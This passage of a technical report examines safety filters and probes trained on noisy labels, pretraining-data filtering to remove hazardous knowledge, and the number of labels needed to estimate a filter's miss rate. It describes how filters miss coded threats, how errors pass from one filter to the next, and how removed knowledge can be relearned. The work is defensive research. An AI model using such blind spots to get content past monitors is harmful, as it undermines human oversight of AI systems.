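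The test was also mild because it flipped labels at random and at equal rates, which keeps 0.5 as the correct threshold. LeanGuard in effect uses that threshold, since it chooses whichever answer scores higher. The LeanGuard column comes from a single training run. Three runs without flips averaged 82.90 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the differences between adjacent rows are only two to four times that standard deviation. "0%" means no added errors, but the original labels already contained mistakes made by people and models.

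A guard with a high F1 score can still perform badly at the thresholds developers use. In a separate test, with no flipped labels, Na set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms. LeanGuard then caught only 44.8% of harmful items, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Like Chegini and colleagues, Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard scoring nearly everything close to 0 or 1. Na did not repeat this test with flipped labels, so the table doesn't show how much label noise would reduce recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

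Na also argues that a reasoning guard would tolerate noisy labels no better. When the guard reasoned about the same input several times, the majority verdict differed from its original verdict on only 5% of inputs, so reasoning seldom corrects a wrong initial judgment. This is plausible, but Na never trained the reasoning guard on flipped labels.

### When labels are few

If random noise works mainly by reducing the effective number of labels, it should hurt most where extra labels still help a lot. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the performance of probes depends on the number of labels, from 32 to a million. For one family of models and one task, telling true statements from false ones, they fitted

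$$E(D) = E_\infty + (0.5 - E_\infty)\,\frac{D_0}{D_0 + D}$$

where $E$ is one minus the AUC, $D$ is the number of labels and $E_\infty$ is the error that remains however many labels there are. $D_0$ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway from guessing to its best. For the version of Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters, their constants give $E_\infty \approx 0.096$ and $D_0 \approx 1{,}230$.

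The table combines this curve with the theory of random flips. Under that theory, 10% noise divides the effective number of labels by 1.56, and 30% noise divides it by 6.25.

| Labels | AUC, no flips | AUC, 10% flips | AUC, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, because Wu and Wei added no noise to their labels. The task is also deliberately hard, because the true and false statements differ only in the words that decide the answer. Sawtell's probe for attempts to change a chatbot's behaviour did well with 55 labels, so its curve would flatten much earlier. The numbers may differ on other tasks, but 30% noise should still do almost no harm where the curve is flat and severe damage where it is steep. Wu and Wei found that one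 task, policy violations, fitted their curves less closely than the others. They suspect the cause is its labels, which mix human votes, listed categories and verdicts from language models.

Experiments with very few labels come mostly from image recognition. One test in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) gives a classifier ten labelled images from each of five classes, 50 in all, with some labels swapped. When the classifier copied the label of the single most similar image, its accuracy fell from 53.0% with clean labels to 40.9% with 30% swapped. With a vote among the five most similar images, accuracy fell less, from 55.0% to 46.5%. An ideal method that excludes every wrongly labelled image lost only 2.8 points, from 73.6% to 70.8%. The methods start from different accuracies, so only the sizes of the drops are comparable, but the wrong labels seem to have done much more damage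 than having fewer images.

Filters can tolerate less label noise than these image classifiers because they have only two classes. When 30% of labels move at random among five classes, the right class keeps 70% of its examples and each wrong class receives only 7.5%. In a filter, all 30% go to the one wrong class. The same caution applies to *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (2023), which trains soft prompts for CLIP on 16 images per class with up to half of the labels wrong. A label that is right half the time still points clearly to the right class when there are a hundred classes, but it carries no information when there are two.

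Simple linear classifiers may be especially sensitive to wrong labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 5% to 20% of labels on handwritten digits lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points. Probes are usually linear too, but they may be less sensitive if a language model's activations separate the classes far more cleanly than image pixels do.

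Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes/no tasks. They asked whether probes do better on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. In one experiment they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and in another they flipped up to 50% of the training labels at random. On average, the autoencoder gave no advantage in either experiment. They did not vary the number of examples and the noise together.

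Small noisy datasets also make it hard to choose between probes. The researchers normally picked the best type of probe for each task by its AUC on held-out validation examples, but they didn't do this with flipped labels, because the validation labels were corrupted too and would have made the choice arbitrary. With equal classes and 30% of labels flipped, two probes with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would appear to score 0.68 and 0.66. That difference of 0.02 is well within the sampling error of 100 validation items, so a developer could easily choose the worse probe, or the wrong layer, in addition to any harm from wrong training labels.

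### Errors with a pattern

Kantamneni and colleagues also found labelling errors that they hadn't introduced themselves. One of their tasks used CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many sentences that were labelled grammatical but that their probes marked as ungrammatical did look ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the models' own mistakes.

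Probes trained on the original labels agreed with the models' majority about as often as those labels did. But on the disputed sentences, a classifier using a single feature from the sparse autoencoder did best, a probe using 128 features came second, and an ordinary probe did considerably worse than both. This is probably because a probe with more freedom to fit its labels also learns more of any pattern in their errors.

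This matters for the many filters that learn from another model's labels. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller filters on those labels. They found that Llama Guard often failed to flag personal information in a set of prompts created to contain it, and that it marked some prompts as safe in two collections of only harmful requests.

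On 5,761 harmful test prompts with independently produced labels, Llama Guard caught 73.6% and a student with half a billion parameters caught 70.8%. DistilBERT, a still smaller model, caught 77.1% but raised false alarms on 10.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard. So a student's overall miss rate can differ from its teacher's. But both Llama Guard and the half-billion-parameter student most often missed hate and defamation, followed by non-violent crime. Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the weakest results to unclear category definitions, which is possible, but errors inherited from the teacher would look much the same.

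*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives, under simplified assumptions, that a student that learns only the teacher's top answer gets an item right under the same condition as the teacher. In the data the teacher learned from, the right label must have been more common than each wrong one by a certain margin. If the student instead learns from the teacher's two likeliest answers, the right label only has to be more common, with no margin. This could help a filter that chooses among many kinds of harm, but not a yes/no filter, because the two likeliest answers are then always "harmful" and "harmless".

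### Overlooked harms and wrong flags

Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can have opposite effects, depending on the direction of the errors. A clear demonstration comes from product search, in Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), *GroundedGEO*. Their system lowers the rank of product listings that make claims without evidence:

$$\text{new score} = \text{relevance} - 40\,U$$

Relevance runs from 0 to 100, and $U$ is the share of a listing's relevant claims labeled "unsupported". One unsupported claim out of four therefore subtracts ten points. Xia and colleagues simulated labels of different quality on 1,950 ranking cases and counted how often each kind of listing stayed in the top three.

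Wrong "unsupported" labels hurt honest listings. When all such labels were right, no honest listing lost its place. When 90% were right, the share of honest listings in the top three fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and when 30% were right, it fell by 20 to 38. Failing to label unsupported claims helped dishonest listings. Their share of the top three fell by 22.3 points when every unsupported claim was labelled, by 16.7 when 80% were, and by 1.7 when 20% were.

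In a safety filter, the first kind of error would add false alarms and the second would add misses. The comparison is limited, though, because these labels are used directly in the ranking, while a filter that learns from labels can average out scattered errors.

Agreement scores don't reveal the direction of the errors. One language model that Xia and colleagues tested as a labeller reached a kappa of 0.44 with human labels, below the 0.60 they had required in advance. Yet 94% of its "unsupported" labels were right, and it caught 82% of the unsupported claims. With its labels, the system pushed down no honest listings and reduced unsupported ones by 79% as much as it did with the reference labels.

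The human labels did worse on this measure, although the two annotators agreed closely (kappa of 0.83). On the ten searches they covered, the share of plain, honest listings in the top three fell from 70% to 40%. Five claims that the annotators had judged unsupported caused the entire drop. Xia and colleagues have not settled whether the annotators were mistaken or just stricter. Five labels could have this large an effect because a short listing has few other claims to dilute the penalty.

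### Finding the wrong labels

Software that looks for wrong labels works well on random flips. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that compares an image classifier's predictions with its training labels. In a collection with 1,000 classes, the audit recovered 97% of the wrong labels that named a random species and 49% of those that named a related one. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to errors on test items. On handwritten digits, one threshold for this estimate caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, the estimates for flipped and correct labels overlapped more.

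This limits how much cleaning the labels can help a filter. Scattered errors are easy to find, but a filter with plenty of data can tolerate them anyway. Consistent mistakes are harder to find, and cleaning can even reinforce them. When most raters mark coded threats as harmless, a check against similar messages will flag the correct labels as errors.

The length of training also matters. After two passes through the training data, the image audit estimated the share of wrong labels to within about two percentage points. Once the model had learned to reproduce nearly all its labels, including the wrong ones, the estimate fell below the true share. LeanGuard was trained for only one pass, which may be part of why it tolerated wrong labels so well.

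Confident learning is a popular method of this kind. It scores each item with a model that wasn't trained on that item, and sets the cut-off for flagging a label from the model's average score for each class. If items labelled harmful score 0.6 on average, an item labelled harmless is flagged when it scores above 0.6. This works better for rare harms than a fixed cut-off of 0.5, because a model trained on few examples of a harm tends to give them all low scores. But because the method relies on the model's scores, it too can miss label errors that the model has learned.

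### When dropping suspects doesn't help

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) tested a procedure for cleaning labels on a large moderation problem, predicting which apps will disappear from Google's app store. The label records only whether an app was gone at a later check. As a sign of rule-breaking, it is wrong when a developer withdraws a harmless app or when Google hasn't yet caught a spam app.

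They used three detectors. The first flags apps that are unusual among those with the same label, the second flags apps whose most similar neighbours mostly have the opposite label, and the third flags apps for which a separate classifier predicts the opposite label. They removed the flagged apps from 609,359 training examples and retrained the model.

| Apps removed from training | Number | AUC |
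|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.791 |
| Unusual for their label | 30,430 | 0.788 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.785 |
| Separate classifier disagrees | 185,451 | 0.768 |
| Flagged by all three | 5,288 | 0.790 |

Removing the flagged apps never helped, and flipping the labels of the apps flagged by all three detectors changed almost nothing. The detectors were probably removing many hard but correctly labelled apps. When a classifier of this quality disagrees with 30% of the labels, many of the disagreements must be its own mistakes.

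Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also trained a model only on apps flagged by all three detectors. Its AUC was 0.25, so it ranked most pairs of apps in the wrong order. They treat this as a sign of inconsistent labels, without claiming that every flagged label is wrong. But the result is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the detectors chose apps whose labels contradicted the general pattern. A model trained on such apps would learn the pattern backwards even if every label were right. There is better evidence in the removals that two malware-scanning tools had independently confirmed. Flagged apps were scarce among them, appearing at 0.43 times the expected rate under the strictest criterion.

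The test labels had the same faults as the training labels, and nobody cleaned them. If a model learned to call uncaught spam apps "stable", the test would count those answers as correct. So the experiment shows that cleaning did not help to predict removals, but not whether it helped to predict rule-breaking. A developer who cleans only the training set of a safety filter would have the same trouble recognising an improvement.

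### Relabelling, other losses and more raters

Correcting wrong labels keeps examples that would otherwise be dropped, but its measured benefits are small so far. Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected the two blind spots in Llama Guard's labels, which affected under 3% of the examples in their main training set, and compared a small filter trained with and without the corrections. With the corrections, recall on harmful prompts was 48.7% instead of 47.8%, and the average F1 across seven categories on the main test was 0.422 instead of 0.443. Both differences are small enough to be chance, since each version was trained only once. The comparison omits the score for personal information, the category with the most corrections, but a gain of 0.10 there would have raised the seven-category average by only 0.014. Leaving out the extra training weight for rare categories had a much larger effect,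 lowering the average F1 by 0.171.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba reports that training its guard model on labels from other models raised F1 slightly, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. It credits the gain to filtering out noisy annotations. The new labels may have helped in other ways, for example by reflecting one policy more consistently. Avinash and colleagues cite the number of labels their teacher model disputed as proof that relabelling mattered, but that number doesn't measure how much the filter improved.

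Changing the loss needs no new labels. Na tried generalised cross-entropy, which is

$$\ell = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability the filter gives to the labelled answer and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. When $q$ is close to 0 this is the ordinary logarithmic loss, and at $q = 1$ it is a symmetric loss, which random flips can't mislead. If the filter gives the labelled answer a probability of only 1%, the ordinary loss is 4.6, but with $q = 0.7$ it is 1.4, so a wrong label on a clear case has less pull. Na also tried label smoothing, which trains the filter towards slightly less than full confidence in every label.

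On the original labels, LeanGuard scored 81.83 with generalised cross-entropy, about a point below its usual average of 82.90, and 82.88 with label smoothing, which is almost no change. Na didn't test either method with flipped labels, so these scores don't show how well the methods protect against wrong labels. *RNNP* (2020) reports that two established methods for noisy labels, both of which train a pair of networks together, overfitted and did poorly with only a few examples per class.

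If errors are random and there are plenty of unlabelled items, it is better to rate more items once each than fewer items several times. Suppose each rater is wrong 10% of the time. The majority label from three raters on one item is wrong 2.8% of the time, which by the theory of flips makes it worth 0.89 of a perfect label. Three single ratings on different items are together worth 1.92 perfect labels. Single ratings are worth more at any error rate below one half.

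Extra raters are most useful when harmful examples are scarce, because the developer can't get three times as many of them, and for the validation set, where every error makes good and bad filters look more alike. This assumes the raters don't all misread the policy in the same way.

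## What happens when a noisy filter selects training data?

Besides filtering what a finished model receives or produces, as in the earlier sections, a developer can filter the training data to remove harmful material before the model learns from it. This is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's other filters. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, the model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The filter may have missed a lot of material, or ordinary programming skill may account for most of the score, and the two results aren't enough to tell these explanations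 apart.

A data filter's mistakes are harder to undo than an output filter's. If an output filter blocks too much, the developer can change its threshold the same day. But when a data filter misses harmful text, the model learns things from it that are hard to remove later, and when the filter flags harmless text, the model loses text it could have learned from.

### Removing medicine from a language model

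Small research models know so little about weapons that researchers can't measure whether a filter has reduced that knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping everything else, including biology, the most closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

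Most data filters keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford's filter judges each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, so it can cut a remark about food poisoning out of an article on farming. Nobody had the labels for single tokens that this requires, so Rathi and Radford made them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into separate features. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the medical ones. Dropping features with unreliable descriptions left 600. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of them, and onwards from there by the same rule, so that the labels covered phrases as well as single medical terms.

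Labelling the whole training set this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on 8.2 million labelled tokens. The probe uses the activations of two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term depends on the words on both sides. The finished filter disagreed with the feature labels on 11% of tokens. Those labels also contain mistakes, so the filter's true error rate could be higher or lower.

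Even with these errors, the filter had a large effect. When it removed individual tokens, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When it removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token filter slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

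### Random errors matter more here

To find out how much a worse filter would cost, Rathi and Radford flipped its decisions at random and trained new models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the filter is right with probability $a$ and each decision flips with probability $r$, a final decision is right when the filter was right and nothing flipped, or when it was wrong and the flip corrected it. The error rate is therefore

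$$\text{error} = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.89$ and $r = 0.10$, this gives $1 - 0.801 - 0.011$, or 18.8%. If errors are equally common on medical and other tokens, the share of medical tokens that reaches the model rises from 11% to 18.8%, so the model trains on about 70% more medical text.

The first few points of added error did the most damage, and further errors did progressively less. In Na's experiment, by contrast, flipping 30% of the labels barely hurt a text filter. A filter can average out scattered mistakes in its labels, but the model trained on the filtered data learns from every medical token the filter wrongly keeps, however many similar tokens it removed.

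Image generators show a similar pattern. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to produce unsafe images.

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

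Increasing the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 1.2% raised the rate of unsafe outputs by about four percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A filter that cuts the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% would therefore help very little, because most of the benefit comes from removing the last few unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, every version of the model produced about 1% unsafe images, so a developer who tested only with those prompts would have noticed no difference.

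The top row also shows a limit that better labels can't remove. A single guard model had labeled the images, so Friedrich and colleagues tried a stricter filter that dropped every image flagged by any of four classifiers. This removed 14.7% of the images but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Missed images probably explain little of that 13.6%, since most of the other classifiers flagged only about 1% of the surviving images. The generator can apparently combine things it learned from harmless images into an unsafe one.

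### Strict thresholds

A developer who can't improve the filter can lower its threshold to remove more. Suppose 50 million of a billion training tokens are medical. A filter that misclassifies 11% of medical tokens and 11% of the rest keeps 5.5 million medical tokens and about 846 million others. Lowering the threshold might leave only 0.5 million medical tokens and 570 million others. The model would then train on an eleventh as much medical text and about two-thirds as much other text as it would at the original threshold. A large enough model can still learn most subjects from what remains.

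Rathi and Radford found that stricter thresholds widened the gap between medicine and other subjects as models grew, though they also made the models worse at everything. They conclude that even bad filters can work well with enough computation. But they varied the threshold on their best classifier, not on one with added errors. A stricter, lower threshold helps when the harmful tokens a filter misses have middling scores. It can't help when labels are flipped at random after the threshold is applied, because a 10% flip rate lets through a tenth of the medical tokens even if the filter catches them all.

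In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested strict filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and on a subject closer to the real concern, biological threats. The first stage of their filter flags any document that contains two or more of 6,178 technical terms. The simple version of the filter removes all flagged documents, which make up 8.42% of the main training set. The other version passes them to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, and removes those that score above 0.0105, a threshold so low that even a document rated 98% likely to be harmless is removed.

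Training had a long main stage and a short final stage with more scientific text, and the team tried every combination of the two versions. The second-to-last column averages two tests of threat-related biology, on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column averages four general tests.

| Main stage | Final stage | Threat-related biology | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
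| Term list | Term list | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Term list | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Term list | 31.0% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models lost most of their advantage over guessing, and the differences between them are too small to rank the filters. The crude term list alone worked about as well as the list with a classifier. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, but they could still use such knowledge when a prompt supplied it.

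The term list was even less precise on ordinary web text than the 44% that O'Brien and colleagues report for a test set of mostly biology papers and other technical documents. They also had a language model label about 75,000 ordinary web documents that the list had flagged, and only 8,538 (11%) were relevant. If that sample is typical, the list unnecessarily removed about 7.5% of all web documents in the training data. General scores barely fell because the team had plenty of text and could train slightly longer on what was left. An equally strict filter would hurt performance more for a developer with little data to spare.

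The effect of the classifier's very low threshold is unclear. The team also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, which dropped 2% of the final-stage documents instead of about 5%, but they left this model out of their comparison of filters.

Strict filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, but not for behaviour such as rudeness, which needs no special facts.

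### Who disappears from the pictures

False alarms do more harm when they fall mostly on one kind of content. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its 2022 image generator. OpenAI started with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category and added more through active learning. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

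To test the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. This may be because filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also have been biased.

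OpenAI then gave some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at $q$, the image gets the weight

$$w = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

An image with $q = 0.8$ is of a kind four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so it counts four times. The classifier had to be fairly weak, because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of image that had become rarer. After reweighting, the frequencies of both words were within 1% of their original values. But reweighting can only amplify images that survived, so it can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely.

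Stability AI had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0 later that year. It used a nudity detector that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe, and trained only on images that scored below 0.1. This excluded even images scored as almost 90% likely to be safe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and made it harder for users to generate people.

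Version 2.1 came out a few weeks later with a looser filter. Stability AI trained the version that makes larger images for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold, then for 155,000 steps at 0.98, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The company says the looser filter improved images of people and still removed adult content, but its announcement gives no miss rate for either threshold, so it is unknown how much more adult content got through.

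OpenAI also loosened its filters. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this increased the amount of training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

### Training that tolerates misses

Some methods are designed to limit the damage from harmful documents that the filter doesn't find. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) keep the harmful documents in the training set and try to confine what the model learns from them to a small part of the network, which they delete afterwards. Documents that the filter confidently labels harmful can change only that part. Documents that it confidently labels harmless train the rest of the network with that part switched off. The remaining documents train the whole network as usual.

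The method still works when some harmful documents go unlabelled, because the reserved part soon becomes the part that handles the unwanted subject. The unlabelled documents then mostly change that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

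This is an easy test, because any Spanish story closely resembles the labelled ones. If the filter misses a kind of harmful text that looks nothing like the labelled examples, that text may not end up in the reserved part. The team's second experiment, which had more realistic errors, used the labels of Wikipedia's own topic classifier to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model lost more biology than one trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, and it kept more of the neighbouring subjects. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

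But it was no harder to reverse than strict filtering. Both models took 350 steps of further training to regain the biology knowledge of an unfiltered model, compared with 325 for a model whose training data excluded only the biology articles. The models had at most 254 million parameters, which made them too small to test on dangerous subjects.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter out the most medical fifth of the training text but still use some of it. Every 50 training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical 5%. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That is still only about as much text as 15 or 20 books. The method also makes false alarms more harmful, because the model trains against a harmless document that scores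 very high instead of just missing it. Using only the highest-scoring documents for this step limits the risk.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models will make misses more or less important. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with model size, but they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and that gap can grow even while the filtered models get better at medicine. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If ordinary misses work the same way, a larger dataset needs a filter with a lower miss rate. For images, Friedrich and colleagues found instead that the share of unsafe data mattered rather than the count. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a set of one million and 20.6% in a set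 of eight million. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

### When one filter labels data for the next

Developers often build a new filter from data that an older one has sorted. The old filter's misses can then become wrong labels for the new one. Suppose a collection contains 900 openly hostile messages and 100 coded threats, all of them harmful. The first filter catches 90% of the hostile messages and 20% of the coded threats. If the developer uses its decisions as labels, 80 coded threats go into the next training set labeled harmless. A second filter that learns these labels well will give coded threats a score of about 0.2 and, at a threshold of 0.5, let them all through. If the second filter then labels the data for a third, every coded threat will be labeled harmless.

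Having people check the flagged messages does not fully solve this. They would confirm 810 hostile messages and 20 coded threats, so coded threats would make up 2.4% of the harmful examples instead of 10%. When OpenAI built the DALL·E 2 filters, its labellers checked images that the current filter had flagged, which reduced false alarms but could not reveal misses. To find misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known positives they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label them. This method finds more examples of a known weakness, but it can still miss kinds of images that have no labelled examples.

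*Deep Ignorance* contains a small case of the same problem. A language model labelled 75,000 web documents, all of which the term list had already flagged, and the team later used some of them to test that list. The list caught 98.02% of the relevant documents among the papers and rewritten papers alone. Adding 1,027 relevant web documents raised this to 98.21%, which is exactly the result if the list catches all 1,027, as it was bound to do because it had already flagged them.

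The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how many relevant web pages avoid the listed terms. About 375 million documents in the main training set passed the list without further review. If one in a thousand of them were relevant, the list would have missed 375,000 relevant documents and caught about 3.9 million, a recall of 91%. O'Brien and colleagues could estimate the real figure by labelling a random sample of the documents that passed.

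Rathi and Radford provide the most direct evidence on training one filter with another's labels, and it is mixed. They trained weak classifiers on up to half of their labelled data, used them to label the other half, and trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was better than the weak one at classifying single tokens but consistently worse at classifying whole documents. This may be because each document provides hundreds of labels for a token classifier but only one for a document classifier, so wrong labels are less likely to average out for the document classifier. The experiment covered only one round of relabelling, so it doesn't show whether the errors would keep growing over more rounds.

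The same team had more success with coarse labels. They asked a language model whether a whole sentence or document was medical and gave every token in it that label. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse at judging single tokens than classifiers trained on token-by-token labels. Language models trained on the data they filtered also kept most of the benefit of filtering, though it grew less with model size. A developer who can't label single tokens can therefore start with sentences, which are much easier to label.

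Filtering can also affect later filters, because probes depend on what the underlying model has learned. Rathi and Radford trained probes on their filtered models and found them almost as good at recognising medical text as probes on unfiltered models, especially at larger sizes. But the probes on filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes a dangerous subject from the training data may still be able to build a probe that blocks the whole subject, but may need a separate model to enforce a policy that allows some parts of it and forbids others.

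## How many labels does it take to show that a filter works?

Testing a filter can take far more labels than training it. Yoon and colleagues trained their classifier for crossed sevens with about 100 labels and tested it with 2,500. The final rate of 0.42% comes from only ten or eleven images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.8%. If they had checked only 100 images, they would most likely have found no crossed sevens, which would also happen fairly often if the true rate were 2%.

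### Zero misses in 299

Suppose a filter catches all $n$ harmful items in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the items are independent random draws, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^n$. The test rules out a miss rate of $m$ or more, with 95% confidence, once that chance is below 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

For $m = 1\%$ this gives 299 harmful items without a miss.

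| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful items needed, no misses | Harmful items needed, one miss | Random outputs to label at 1% prevalence, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 299,500 |

The last column is the number of harmful items divided by the prevalence. At the 0.04% prevalence of self-harm content in OpenAI's sampled prompts, finding 299 harmful items would take about 750,000 labels. Measuring the false alarm rate takes far fewer labels because harmless items are so common. By the same rule, 299 harmless items without a false alarm support a rate below 1%.

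Even good filters often fail a zero-miss test. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 items. A developer can allow for one miss by using 473 items, but has to fix that number in advance, because adding items until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

The items also have to resemble the inputs the filter will get in use. A test with 299 rewordings of one attack shows little beyond how the filter handles that attack. OpenAI's image-generator test had 27 misses among 685 harmful images. That supports a miss rate below about 5.4%, but only for prompts written to provoke such images.

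Trying several versions of a filter on the same test set requires more labels, because one of them may pass by luck. A simple remedy is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of versions. With 20 versions, each has to catch 597 harmful items instead of 299.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to guard models controlled by a written prompt. They generated 20 prompts and used held-out attacks to calculate an upper limit on each prompt's miss rate. Among the prompts whose limit was low enough, they kept the one that let through the largest number of harmless inputs. Their limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, reduces to the zero-miss rule when there are no misses. They allowed a 10% chance of error and aimed for miss rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, far above the 1% in the example.

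In four of twelve settings for detecting hidden or direct attacks on a chatbot's instructions, none of the 20 prompts qualified. A second method, which rewrites prompts in response to earlier results while limiting the information it uses from the held-out attacks, found a qualifying prompt in every setting. All the selected prompts stayed within their targets on fresh test items. However, meeting a stricter target could mean blocking more harmless inputs. With GPT-4o mini on one dataset, the second method's prompt blocked 42% of harmless inputs at the 10% target and 14% at the 30% target.

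Jawad and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model changes. It also covers only single attempts. In a separate test on one dataset, a prompt chosen for the 10% target still missed no more than 7% of attacks when the attacker had 100 tries, but that result is not part of the guarantee.

### Labelling where the misses are

A developer can save labels by sampling more heavily from the outputs most likely to be harmful. The earlier filter screens a million outputs. It blocks 19,400, of which 9,500 are harmful, and passes 980,600, of which 500 are harmful. Suppose that 400 of those 500 misses are among the 20,000 passed outputs with the highest scores. A random sample of 3,000 of the million outputs would contain about 30 harmful ones, of which the filter would have missed one or two, too few to estimate its miss rate well.

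Instead, the developer can label 1,000 blocked outputs, 1,000 passed outputs with high scores and 1,000 of the remaining passed outputs. These samples would contain about 490, 20 and 0 harmful outputs, respectively. Scaling each count up to the size of its group gives about 9,500 harmful outputs caught and 400 missed. The estimated miss rate is therefore 4%, compared with the true 5%.

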